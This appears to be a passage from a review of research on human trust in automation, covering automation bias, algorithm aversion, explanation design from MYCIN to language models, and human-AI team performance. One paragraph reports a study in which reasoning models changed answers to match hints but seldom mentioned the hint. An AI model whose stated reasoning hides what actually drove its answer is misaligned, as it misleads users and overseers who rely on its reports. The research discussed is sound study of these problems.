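Performance is a percentage, and the fault is coded from 1 (15 percent) to 4 (35 percent). Suppose performance stays at 80 percent and trust has settled at 9.1. A 30 percent fault, coded 3, reduces trust to 6.9. If the fault disappears, trust recovers to 8.7 on the next trial and 8.9 on the one after. If the fault persists, predicted trust falls towards 6.0. In the experiments, trust stopped falling once operators understood a lasting fault and learned to work around it.

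Lee and See report that a small fault in a controller damaged trust more when its effects were unpredictable than a large, constant fault that operators could compensate for. Operators also kept trusting similar controllers that worked independently of the faulty one.

### Trust against self-confidence

In the 1992 experiment, trust alone did not predict who would use the automation. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists three correlations between trust and use from that experiment, all between −0.17 and −0.23. If anything, the more trusting operators used the automation slightly less.

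In their 1994 paper, Lee and Moray added the operator's confidence in running the plant by hand. People tended to use the automatic controller when

trust in the machine > confidence in their own control

Suppose that two operators' trust follows the numbers above. One rates her own control at 8 and the other rates his at 6.

| Trial | Trust | Operator with confidence of 8 | Operator with confidence of 6 |
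|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | Automatic | Automatic |
| During the fault | 6.9 | Manual | Automatic |
| After the fault | 8.7 | Automatic | Automatic |

Both lose the same amount of trust, but only the more confident one takes over.

Real operators did not switch between manual and automatic control so neatly. In Lee and Moray's full model, the share of time an operator spends in automatic control depends on his trust in the automation minus his confidence in his own manual control, on his general liking for automation, and on how much he used it last time. An operator who has switched to manual may therefore stay there after his trust has recovered. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in use of the three controllers. That is a large share,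 but some of it reflects habit and personal bias, which the model also includes.

Other evidence supports the idea that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and used it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one. Patton also found that people in simulated warehouse and ship-identification tasks used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

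The rule describes what people tend to do, which can be a mistake. Suppose the controller keeps the juice safe on 95 percent of trials and the operator manages 85 percent. If he rates his trust in the controller at 7 and his confidence in himself at 8, he will take over and triple the failures. Such mistakes are likely because people judge their own ability poorly. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

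### Matching trust to the machine

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not. Disuse is rejecting a machine that would help. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without enough thought for the people who must work with the result. If a hospital installs an alarm that constantly gives false warnings, that is abuse, and if a nurse then ignores a genuine warning, that is disuse.

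Lee and See explained misuse and disuse through trust, which they defined as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. People's actions do not always match this attitude. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because he is overloaded. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust helps form an intention, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on it.

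They sorted the grounds for trust into three kinds of information:

- **Performance** is what the machine does, including how often it has worked.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether this use is one they intended.

A doctor might trust a program that reads chest scans because it has been right for months. If she also knows that it was designed only for adults, she has a reason to doubt its reading of a child's scan before it makes a mistake. According to Lee and See, trust based on performance alone is more fragile because a few failures can remove the only reason for it.

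They also proposed three ways to test whether trust is appropriate. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Resolution is how precisely that trust reflects differences in capability. Specificity is how closely it is tied to a particular function of the machine, or to the machine's capability at a given moment.

Suppose the scan program is right about 95 percent of adults and 65 percent of children, and a clinic sees equal numbers of each. A doctor who expects it to be right 80 percent of the time for every patient is perfectly calibrated on average, so an average trust score would not reveal a problem. But her trust lacks resolution and specificity, so she will doubt the program too much with adults and too little with children.

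Mistakes in trust can also sustain themselves. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump runs it by hand, and so never sees the automation work well. An operator who trusts the pump watches it less, misses some of its faults, and so keeps trusting it. If two people begin with slightly different attitudes, one may end up using the machine almost always and the other almost never. This feedback is the most useful part of Lee and See's account, because it explains how the same machine can be both misused and disused.

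### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The most cited one, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, asks people to rate statements about a particular system. Other questionnaires ask about a person's general tendency to trust technology.

Reliance is what a person does, so researchers can measure it, for example by how long an operator leaves the automation on or how often a doctor follows its advice. Some researchers distinguish acting on a machine's alarm, which they call compliance, from doing nothing because the machine is silent.

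Counting agreement is not enough, though. In this example, an AI advises two doctors on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 50 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All advice followed | 68 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Both doctors follow the AI equally often, but Doctor A accepts only 20 percent of its errors, while Doctor B accepts 90 percent. These figures overstate reliance if the doctors would have given some of the same answers without the AI. Researchers can measure reliance better by recording each person's answer before showing the advice.

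For numerical estimates, researchers can then calculate how far the person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely.

### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested misuse in a simulated flight task. Students monitored gauges that they knew were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it noticed the event only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students working alone. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. Missing the events was an omission error, and following the wrong advice was a commission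 error. Both are forms of automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice, or assume nothing is wrong when it gives none, instead of checking other evidence.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In a related simulator study, pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine even though other indicators showed no fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

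Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found the opposite failure, which they called algorithm aversion. In several of their studies, people could earn money for accurate forecasts of how well business students had done, and they chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. People who had first watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

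Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) then reported "algorithm appreciation". In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. On average, those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people.

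These findings are more compatible than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg's had not. Skitka's students could have caught their aid's mistakes by reading the gauges, but people who no longer check an aid don't discover the errors that would make them stop trusting it.

Reliance also depends on what the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, but many of Dietvorst's participants compared the algorithm with their own judgement. A weight of 0.45 on advice leaves slightly more than half the weight on the person's first guess, so someone who weighs advice this way might well reject the algorithm if forced to choose between the two. The same person could therefore show both appreciation and aversion. Participants in Logg's research also showed a weaker preference for algorithms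 when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence accounts for most of this. Seeing an error lowers trust in the machine, and expertise raises confidence in oneself. But the comparison does not explain why Dietvorst's participants also chose other people's forecasts over the model's. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Some of the aversion may therefore be a dislike of giving up control.

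### How well trust predicts reliance

How much people say they trust a machine only weakly predicts how much they rely on it. Patton averaged the published correlations between trust and reliance and found 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also concluded that the correlation across people was quite low.

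Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust and reliance, which later writers often cited. Patton's table lists correlations of 0.71 for one of their experiments and −0.16 for the other. Each experiment had only six people, so almost any correlation could have arisen by chance.

Questionnaires about general attitudes can even predict the opposite of what people do. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of potential complacency caught 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. Some studies of trust between people have found a similar pattern.

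The question is hard to answer partly because "trust" covers several things. A person may be trusting by temperament, trust machines in a certain kind of situation, or have learned to trust one machine from experience. Patton cites a review that found more than 30 ways of measuring trust. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that trust scales were measuring two different things. Some researchers also measure trust by reliance itself, which makes it circular to say that trust explains reliance.

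Defenders of trust have a good reply to part of this criticism. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, and they listed workload, effort, risk and self-confidence among the other influences. Lee and Moray also studied how an operator's reliance changes as trust changes, which a correlation across people does not measure. Suppose one operator rates her trust at 8 and uses the automation 40 percent of the time, while another rates his at 5 and uses it 70 percent of the time. After a fault, both ratings fall by 2 points and both operators cut their use by 20 percentage points. Each operator's use falls with trust, even though the more trusting operator uses the automation less.

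Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together in experiments that vary the machine's reliability, which fits this reply. But these experiments do not prove that trust causes reliance. An operator who sees a machine improve has a good reason to use it more, and may report more trust for the same reason. The evidence supports using trust to track how one person responds to a machine over time, but gives little support for using a questionnaire to predict who will rely on it too much.

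How often people look at a machine may be a better sign of trust than whether they use it. After excluding one study that measured monitoring differently, Patton found a correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, meaning that people who trusted a machine more tended to look at it less. This result rests on very few studies, but it fits Lee's finding that operators checked untrusted controllers more often.

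### Pilots and doctors with recent systems

The gap between trust and reliance also appears among professionals. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) asked 17 active-duty military aviators to do four tasks at once on a computer, with automation available for each. The automation was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent in others. The aviators' general tendency to trust technology predicted how much they said they trusted this system, but neither measure predicted how much they used it.

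The aviators' tasks and workload predicted their reliance on the automation better than their answers to the trust questionnaire did. They were more likely to switch it on for tracking a target and managing resources, two tasks that need constant adjustment. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to use it when they reported a high workload. Seventeen people are too few, however, to rule out a modest effect of trust.

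Language models raise the problem in a new form because they give fluent advice on almost any case. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) tested how readily doctors change their minds. Fifty US doctors watched a video of an actor with chest pain, answered questions about what to do, and could revise their answers after consulting GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent among doctors who saw a white male patient and from 63 to 80 percent among those who saw a Black female patient. The doctors were clearly willing to learn from the model, although some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

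The same willingness is dangerous when the advice is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those given unaltered advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

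That average includes the three cases where both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average. The doctors' training and their freedom to consult other sources or ignore the AI were not enough to protect them from its errors.

The experiment measured how doctors respond to wrong advice, but provides little evidence of how often they will receive it. If a model gave bad advice in 1 case in 20 instead of 1 in 2, the same loss per error would lower the average score by only 1.4 points, and good advice in the other cases might more than offset that loss. But Lee and See's feedback loop suggests that the loss per error may grow as models improve, because doctors will see fewer mistakes and have less reason to check, so they may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

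Telling doctors to trust AI less would not solve this, because they would also reject more good advice. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, found that confident users tend to reject correct advice while unconfident users tend to accept wrong advice. A warning might make both groups rely on AI less, even though the confident users need to rely on it more. More promising experiments in the review gave people feedback to help them match their confidence to their accuracy. They rejected less good advice and made better decisions without any change to the AI, though this took them more mental effort.

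## Do transparency and explanations improve decisions?

People need some way to tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice, and designers have tried to provide one by disclosing more about the machine. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, Endsley (2023) distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency is how well an operator can see, during the work, what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Explainability is a machine's capacity to give reasons for a particular output, usually afterwards. For example, if ice is building up on an aircraft's wings, a display of how much control input the autopilot is applying to keep the wings level gives the crew transparency, while a later account of why it held its heading is an explanation.

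In Endsley's view, the display supports awareness in the moment, while the explanation mainly improves the pilot's mental model for the next flight. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) adds that people rarely have time for complex explanations when making decisions in real time. The National Academies committee took a similar view, but reported that some researchers doubt whether people in combat can spare attention even for a live display. Those researchers would instead provide the information in training, briefings and debriefings.

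### MYCIN's replayed rules

The first well-known explanations came from MYCIN, a medical adviser that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. It used if-then rules from specialists, each with a number for how strongly the conclusion followed. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could achieve it, and asked the doctor for any fact that a rule needed. It recorded each goal and rule as it went. If the doctor typed WHY, the program printed, in English, the rule that had prompted its question, and a second WHY showed the next goal up. Typing HOW traced the reasoning in the other direction, to the source of a fact.

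*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example that runs roughly as follows. MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's family. It lists three laboratory findings already established and adds that, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 out of 1) for a certain family of gut bacteria. The doctor types WHY again and learns that the family will help to identify the organism itself. The doctor then types HOW about one of the three findings, that the organism can live with or without oxygen, and MYCIN cites the rule that inferred it. For another finding, the result of a stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question, so a doctor who had entered the wrong result could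 catch the mistake.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of nine human prescribers, including five Stanford specialists. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's acceptable, against an average of 55.5 percent for the five specialists. The best specialist scored 62.5 percent, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the test is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The experts saw no explanations, so the result does not show that MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands helped anyone to prescribe.

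William Clancey found out how little the explanations contained when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that the rule leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor needs to know the reason to see when to break the rule, for instance if a child might die and no other drug will work.

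The order of MYCIN's questions could be even less informative. A question about alcoholism might come before one about steroids just because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule earlier. Replaying the rules therefore showed accurately what the program had done but did not always give a medical reason for it. Clancey also noted that doctors often cannot justify the rules they themselves follow, so a human adviser might not have given much better explanations.

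According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanation feature grew out of a command for finding programming errors, and its later aims included education, acceptance and persuasion. MYCIN's builders thought that doctors, who are responsible for acting on the advice, must understand it and sometimes be persuaded that it is right. This is reasonable when the advice is right, but an explanation that persuades a doctor to accept wrong advice does harm.

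### Showing an agent's plans and doubts

For a machine that acts while the operator watches, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, worked out what a display should contain. They adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In this example, a software agent proposes how to inspect an unknown boat near a military base:

| Level | What the display adds | Example |
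|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed action | Send the patrol boat and one drone |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered | The other drone is faster but short of fuel |
| 3 | Its projections, with their uncertainty | Arrival in six minutes, but the unknown boat's speed is a rough estimate |

Chen and colleagues did not require all three levels every time, because an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the likely outcome. They also did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a good display should lower the operator's trust in an unreliable agent. They measured success by correct use (accepting the agent's suggestion when it is right) and correct rejection (overriding it properly when it is wrong).

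Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of disclosure. In three of the eight missions at each level, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's wishes.

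According to the National Academies report, adding the agent's reasoning to the basic information raised correct use by 11 percent and correct rejection by 12 percent. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14 percent, but correct use by only 2 percent. Participants did not take longer to respond, and their workload did not increase.

These are good results, but the agent was wrong in three of every eight missions, far more often than anyone would accept in service. If the figures are percentage points, the uncertainty display improved decisions by 2 points when the agent was right and 14 when it was wrong, or (5 × 2 + 3 × 14) ÷ 8 = 6.5 points overall. With an agent that was wrong only once in 20 missions, the same display would add about 2.6 points, although each extra error caught might still save a life. The participants also had the information that the agent lacked. An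 operator who knows that the commander wants the boat followed quietly can see from the agent's reasoning that it accounted only for speed, but the same reasoning might look sound to an operator who doesn't know this.

Other experiments have only partly matched these results. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies, including Mercado's. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies further detail made it worse. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carried an infantry squad's supplies. People understood and predicted the robot better when its display included projections, but adding information about uncertainty didn't help further. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues,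 information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed them down and increased their workload.

A 2022 review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues nevertheless found significant benefits from transparency, so a sensible default is to show at least the agent's plan and the main reason for it. Designers have to test how much more to show for each task.

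### Opaque models and DARPA's programme

MYCIN's designers could print its rules because people had written them. A neural network stores what it learns from examples as millions or billions of numbers, and even its developers may not know which features of a case it uses. As neural networks began to outperform systems with written rules, explanation became a research problem again.

One common way to explain a program's output is to change the input and measure the effect. Suppose a program gives a chest X-ray a 90 percent chance of showing pneumonia. The technique hides a small patch of the image, runs the program again, and repeats this for every patch. If hiding part of the left lung lowers the figure to 35 percent, that area appears bright on a heatmap laid over the X-ray. If the hospital's label in the corner is bright instead, a doctor can see that the program has learned to use something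 irrelevant. But if the lung is bright, the doctor learns only that this area affected the result, and the program may still have misinterpreted it.

DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in August 2016. The programme aimed to make learned models easier to understand without making them less accurate, and to help people trust and manage them appropriately. Research teams worked on it from 2017 to 2021, and their experiments involved about 12,700 participants.

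In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and the programme's other managers reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they were more helpful when the AI was wrong. But the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. The teams used different tasks and measures, so these findings do not show how large a benefit to expect.

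Druce and colleagues, who worked in the programme, were more pessimistic. According to Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, they found that people readily formed very inaccurate ideas of how an AI worked and held on to them when corrected. Endsley adds that the new techniques have often been more useful to developers than to users. This makes sense because a developer can study a thousand heatmaps to find a fault in a model, while a doctor treating a patient has only one.

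Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that designers should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She pointed out that an explanation of such a model is only an approximation, since a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. She wanted models simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of factors with points to add up. Such models avoid the problem of false explanations but do not guarantee better oversight. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people predict apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's whole formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because they had too much to look at.

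### More acceptance, right or wrong

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI's advice. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. Adding explanations did not make decisions more accurate, but it made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

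These effects can cancel out. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, people accept 90 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, so they get 72 + 10 = 82 correct. Explanations raise the two rates to 95 and 70 percent, and the total is 76 + 6 = 82. Accuracy is unchanged, but people now accept 14 of the AI's errors instead of 10. If following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, they are worse off.

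Bansal's participants were online workers with little at stake, and professionals might use explanations better. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model used. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. Clinicians could have seen from the heatmaps that the biased model was using irrelevant features, but the 2.3-point difference between having heatmaps and not having them could be due to chance. Such heatmaps may still have a modest benefit, but the experiment shows that they should not be the main protection against a faulty model.

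An explanation may raise trust even when it contains no meaningful information. The National Academies report cites experiments in which people relied too much on automation after receiving such explanations. People may treat the presence of reasons as a sign of competence without examining the reasons themselves.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) suspected that people were not engaging with explanations. They borrowed a technique from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think. In their experiment, 199 people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by choosing an ingredient to replace. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it.

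The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, though people still followed some wrong advice. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that chose a design by asking its doctors which they liked might choose a less safe one. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the method may help least where over-reliance is most likely. Forcing also takes time and effort. Samu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment on meal planning for diabetes in which prompts to reflect often lowered both trust and performance.

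The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposes removing the recommendation. In his approach, which he calls evaluative AI, the person names the options and the machine gives evidence for and against each. A doctor who suspects a heart attack would see which findings support that diagnosis and which count against it, and could then ask the same about a blood clot in the lung. The doctor has no recommended answer to accept, and the machine can point out evidence against the diagnosis the doctor favours. Woods had made a similar suggestion in 1985, that programs criticise a user's plan.

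Thao Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version in which people estimated house prices. It used the weight of evidence, the logarithm of Edwards's likelihood ratio, so a positive weight supports an option and a negative weight counts against it. People made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with a recommendation and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they also rejected good advice slightly more often.

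The strongest objection to Miller's proposal comes from Meehl's studies, because the proposal leaves the person to combine the evidence. If the model is reliable and the cases are routine, withholding its conclusion could cause more wrong decisions than it prevents. The proposal is more attractive for unusual cases, where the person may know a decisive fact that the model lacks.

### Reasoning written by language models

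MYCIN printed the rules it had used, whereas a language model writes its explanation in fluent prose, which readers tend to find convincing. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

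Gaole He and colleagues (2025) let people question an AI about its advice on loan applications. Samu and colleagues report that these conversational explanations raised trust but also increased over-reliance, especially when they sounded human, and that people understood less about which features mattered.

In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on a language model's right and wrong answers alike. But people relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A source lets readers check the answer against something outside the model, and a contradiction shows that at least one of the model's statements is false. A more polished model may contradict itself less often without being right more often, and readers would then lose that warning.

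A model's stated reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to later ones.

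A model's explanation could mislead a doctor if it leaves out something that influenced the model's answer. Suppose a referral letter suggests pneumonia, and the model adopts that suggestion but cites only the patient's cough and temperature. The doctor may take the model's answer as an independent second opinion and so count the letter twice.

A model's stated reasoning can be useful even when it is not a true record of how the model reached its answer. If a model shows the calculation behind a drug dose, a pharmacist can redo it and find a misplaced decimal point. The calculation needs to be correct and complete, but the pharmacist does not need to know whether the model actually used it. An argument cannot be checked this way if it depends on a judgement, such as how ill a patient looks.

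### When disclosure reveals an error

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed that the effort of checking an AI's answer affects whether explanations reduce over-reliance. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI that suggested which exit was correct. An explanation that traced the route made it easy to see whether the path ran through a wall. Such explanations reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes, where checking without help took a lot of work, but made little difference in easy ones. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) similarly argued, from earlier studies, that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people verify the answer.

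Whether people can check a machine's advice accounts for much of the conflicting evidence. The operators in Mercado's study could compare the agent's reasoning with intelligence the agent lacked. Jabbour's clinicians had only a heatmap, which they could not use to check a diagnosis in a comparable way. Samu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which groups classified mushrooms with an AI's help. Explanations helped the groups avoid the AI's errors and improved their final accuracy, but individuals benefited less. The groups took longer to decide, but members of a group can raise objections that a person working alone does not think of.

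Disclosure therefore helps people detect errors when they have the time and the means to check what it shows against their own knowledge or another source. Otherwise it mostly makes the advice more persuasive. A hospital choosing between two displays should test both on cases that include known errors, and count how many errors doctors catch and how much good advice they reject with each. If it chose by asking doctors whether they understand and trust the system, it could pick the display that misleads them more.

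## Do people and machines together decide better than either alone?

Doctors who catch more of an AI's errors may still be less accurate than the AI working alone. Researchers therefore hold a person working with a machine to two standards. Augmentation means that the person with the machine does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with the machine does better than the better of the two alone:

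augmentation: pair > person

synergy: pair > person, and pair > machine

Augmentation, meaning that the pair decides better than the person alone, is the relevant standard when the law requires a person to decide, as with bail. It is not enough when the machine could decide alone, because a pair can outperform the person and still make more errors than the machine would.

### Choosing sides in a disagreement

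Suppose a decision aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person is right in 70, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 56 cases (0.8 × 0.7 × 100) and both are wrong in 6. Their answers differ in the other 38, where the aid is right 24 times and the person 14.

If the person sees the aid's answer and then decides, only these 38 cases matter. To beat the aid's score of 80, the person must choose correctly in more than 24 of them (63 percent). Choosing by coin toss would score 75 on average. A person who accepts the aid's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where it is right, and rejects it in 10 of the 14 where it is wrong, scores 84.

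The task gets harder as the aid improves. In this table the person is always right in 70 cases:

| Cases the aid gets right alone | Disagreements | Right choices needed to beat the better party | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | More than 28 (61%) | 88 |
| 70 | 42 | More than 21 (50%) | 91 |
| 80 | 38 | More than 24 (63%) | 94 |
| 90 | 34 | More than 27 (79%) | 97 |

Synergy is easier to achieve in the first row than it looks, because the person there is more accurate than the aid. The person would make exactly 28 right choices by ignoring the aid, so a few well-judged changes of mind are enough. With the 90-percent aid, a person who ignores it makes only 7 right choices out of 34.

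In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning two parties' stated probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The theorem assumes that each party's probabilities are accurate on average, so that events they call 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time. To settle disagreements safely, a designer therefore needs to know something about how the two parties' errors are related. One arrangement still offers a guarantee. In it, one party corrects only the other's obvious errors, as Meehl's forecaster does by overruling the formula only on learning of a broken leg.

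### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. They put the experiments' 370 comparisons on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores.

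People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74 percent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Results varied widely around the average. In 44 percent of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks, the pair was more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. Decision tasks as a whole showed a loss (−0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 comparisons this could be due to chance.

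Which party was stronger alone made a larger difference. Where the person was stronger, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was stronger, the pair fell short of it (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

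They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but some of this pattern would appear even if it weren't. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems in the sample, and a person who is more accurate than the AI will be right more often when the two disagree, so they lose little by leaning towards their own first answer.

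The original experiment, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), suggests another explanation. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers. It was right in 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of 10 from two difficult groups, or 22 of 30 overall, although the researchers told participants it was 90 percent accurate. Some participants, including the bird-watchers who did better than both people alone and the AI alone, also saw a warning whenever a case belonged to one of the difficult groups. Without the warning, people accepted the AI's wrong answers and confused two kinds of woodpecker that they could tell apart on their own.

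The warnings did not help people correct the AI on the hotel reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever the screen showed an accuracy below 50 percent would have scored 19 + 7 = 26 out of 30, or 87 percent. The human-AI pairs scored 69 percent. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. On the woodpecker task, by contrast, participants could look at the picture again.

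### The same question for generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older programs that classify or predict. In October 2026 the same team published an analysis of generative AI, which produces text or images and includes today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, screened and read them, and extracted the results. The agents will keep adding new papers. The researchers and a separate AI each checked 30 papers at every stage.

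The first published run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, could be used to test whether the pair beat the better of the person or the AI working alone. On average, the pair did worse (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

Two analyses of almost entirely different experiments found the same pattern. They do not show that generative AI has made the shortfall worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments found larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

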